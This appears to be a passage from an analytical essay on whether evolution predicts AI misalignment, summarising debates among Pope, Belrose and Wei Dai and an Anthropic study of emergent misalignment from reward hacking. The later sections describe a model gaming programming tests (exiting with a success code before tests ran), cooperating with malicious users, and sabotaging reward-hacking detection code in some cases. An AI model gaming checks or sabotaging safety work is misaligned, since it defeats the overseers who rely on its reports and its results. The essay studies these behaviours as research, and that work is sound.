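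Both replies describe choices that developers could reverse. If they stopped reading models' reasoning, or let models update their own weights during months of independent work, AI development would fit Pope's description of evolution better. Those changes would affect the argument far more than the number of bits researchers select.

### Does more feedback make a goal easier to learn?

A commenter on Pope's post draws another argument from it, that gradient descent gives AI systems far more feedback than evolution gave the human reward system. The usual case for misalignment depends on this difference not mattering, and the commenter said he occasionally changes his mind about whether it matters.

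In the comments on *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that evolution suggests alignment should be easy, as long as developers can reward what they want often enough. In her view, genetic fitness is a very hard goal to teach because the results are rare and mostly come after the learner's death. But people get frequent feedback on food, sex, love and revenge during their lives, and they learn to care about these things fairly reliably.

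Wei Dai drew a gloomier lesson from the same facts. Evolution didn't get humans to pursue genetic fitness itself, so they ended up with easier goals that worked well enough until contraception and processed food came along. Developers who can't teach a model exactly what they want may also have to settle for something easier.

He also raised the counterexample of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to care about humanity not wasting its very long-term future and can't have learned this from frequent rewards. Belrose answered that such goals came from thousands of years of cultural development, and that developers could teach them to a model much faster by training it to imitate the human thinking that leads to them. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope makes the related point that training data contain many examples of people with several broad goals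 and few of people with a single narrow one.

Neither side distinguishes how much feedback there is from what the feedback is about. Suppose a coding model could be learning either to write code that does what the user asked or to write code that passes the tests. If both goals lead to the same score on every task, the scores don't change the odds of one goal over the other. A million such scores can provide a million bits of information about how to write code without providing any about which goal the model has.

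Now suppose the two goals lead to different code on one task in 10,000, so that a million tasks include 100 where they differ. Training on those 100 pushes the model towards the intended goal if careful people grade the code, but towards passing tests if the grade is just whether the tests pass. More feedback makes a model learn more precisely what the grader measures, which is good only if the grader measures the right thing.

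The difference in quantity also depends on the stage of training. A million pass-or-fail attempts in reinforcement learning supply at most a million bits. Selection on humans since the split from chimpanzees may have supplied as little as 250,000 bits or as much as 150 million, so reinforcement learning has no clear advantage over it. Pretraining does, because a trillion tokens might teach a large model around 100 billion bits. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, including text by liars and villains, and those bits don't determine which of the characters it has learned will answer users.

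Belrose's argument is therefore best read as being about what developers could do. They can give a model frequent, direct feedback on honesty or obedience, which evolution could never do for fitness. Whether they succeed depends on how good that feedback is in the rare cases where the right goal and a convenient substitute call for different behavior.

### What trained models show

*The evolution argument sucks* argues that this debate is out of date. In 2005, evolution may have been a reasonable guide to the goals of future AI systems, but researchers can now train a model and see what it does. Similarly, someone predicting the casualties of a particular war might start with the average of past wars if they know nothing else. Once they know who is fighting and with what weapons, the average hardly matters.

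*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines the kind of faulty grading described above. It studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because such cheating worked on them. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before the tests had run.

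The model learned to cheat on the programming tasks, as Anthropic's researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores also got worse on tests for unrelated kinds of misalignment, which the tasks had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

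After standard safety training on ordinary chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned on some tasks where it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the training had fixed the problem.

The result supports the general worry that a system trained to do one thing can end up pursuing another. But it doesn't look much like the human case. Selection favoured a taste for sugar because it helped people survive, whereas sabotaging safety research did nothing to raise the model's score on programming tasks. Other work on emergent misalignment suggests a more likely explanation, which is that cheating made the model more like the dishonest characters in its pretraining text. Evolution has no equivalent of those characters, and nobody would have predicted this failure by studying evolution.

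The remedy, a form of inoculation prompting, supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic's researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Although the grader and the cheating stayed practically the same, the model's wider behaviour changed because the cheating no longer implied bad character. The inoculation prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) had a similar effect.

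The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary training. The researchers told the model how to cheat and picked tasks that rewarded cheating, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident. They also knew what to look for. Still, their remedy was only a line of text, which is encouraging for a research loop that supplies few bits. But they had to search deliberately for misalignment outside the programming tasks to see that a remedy was needed.
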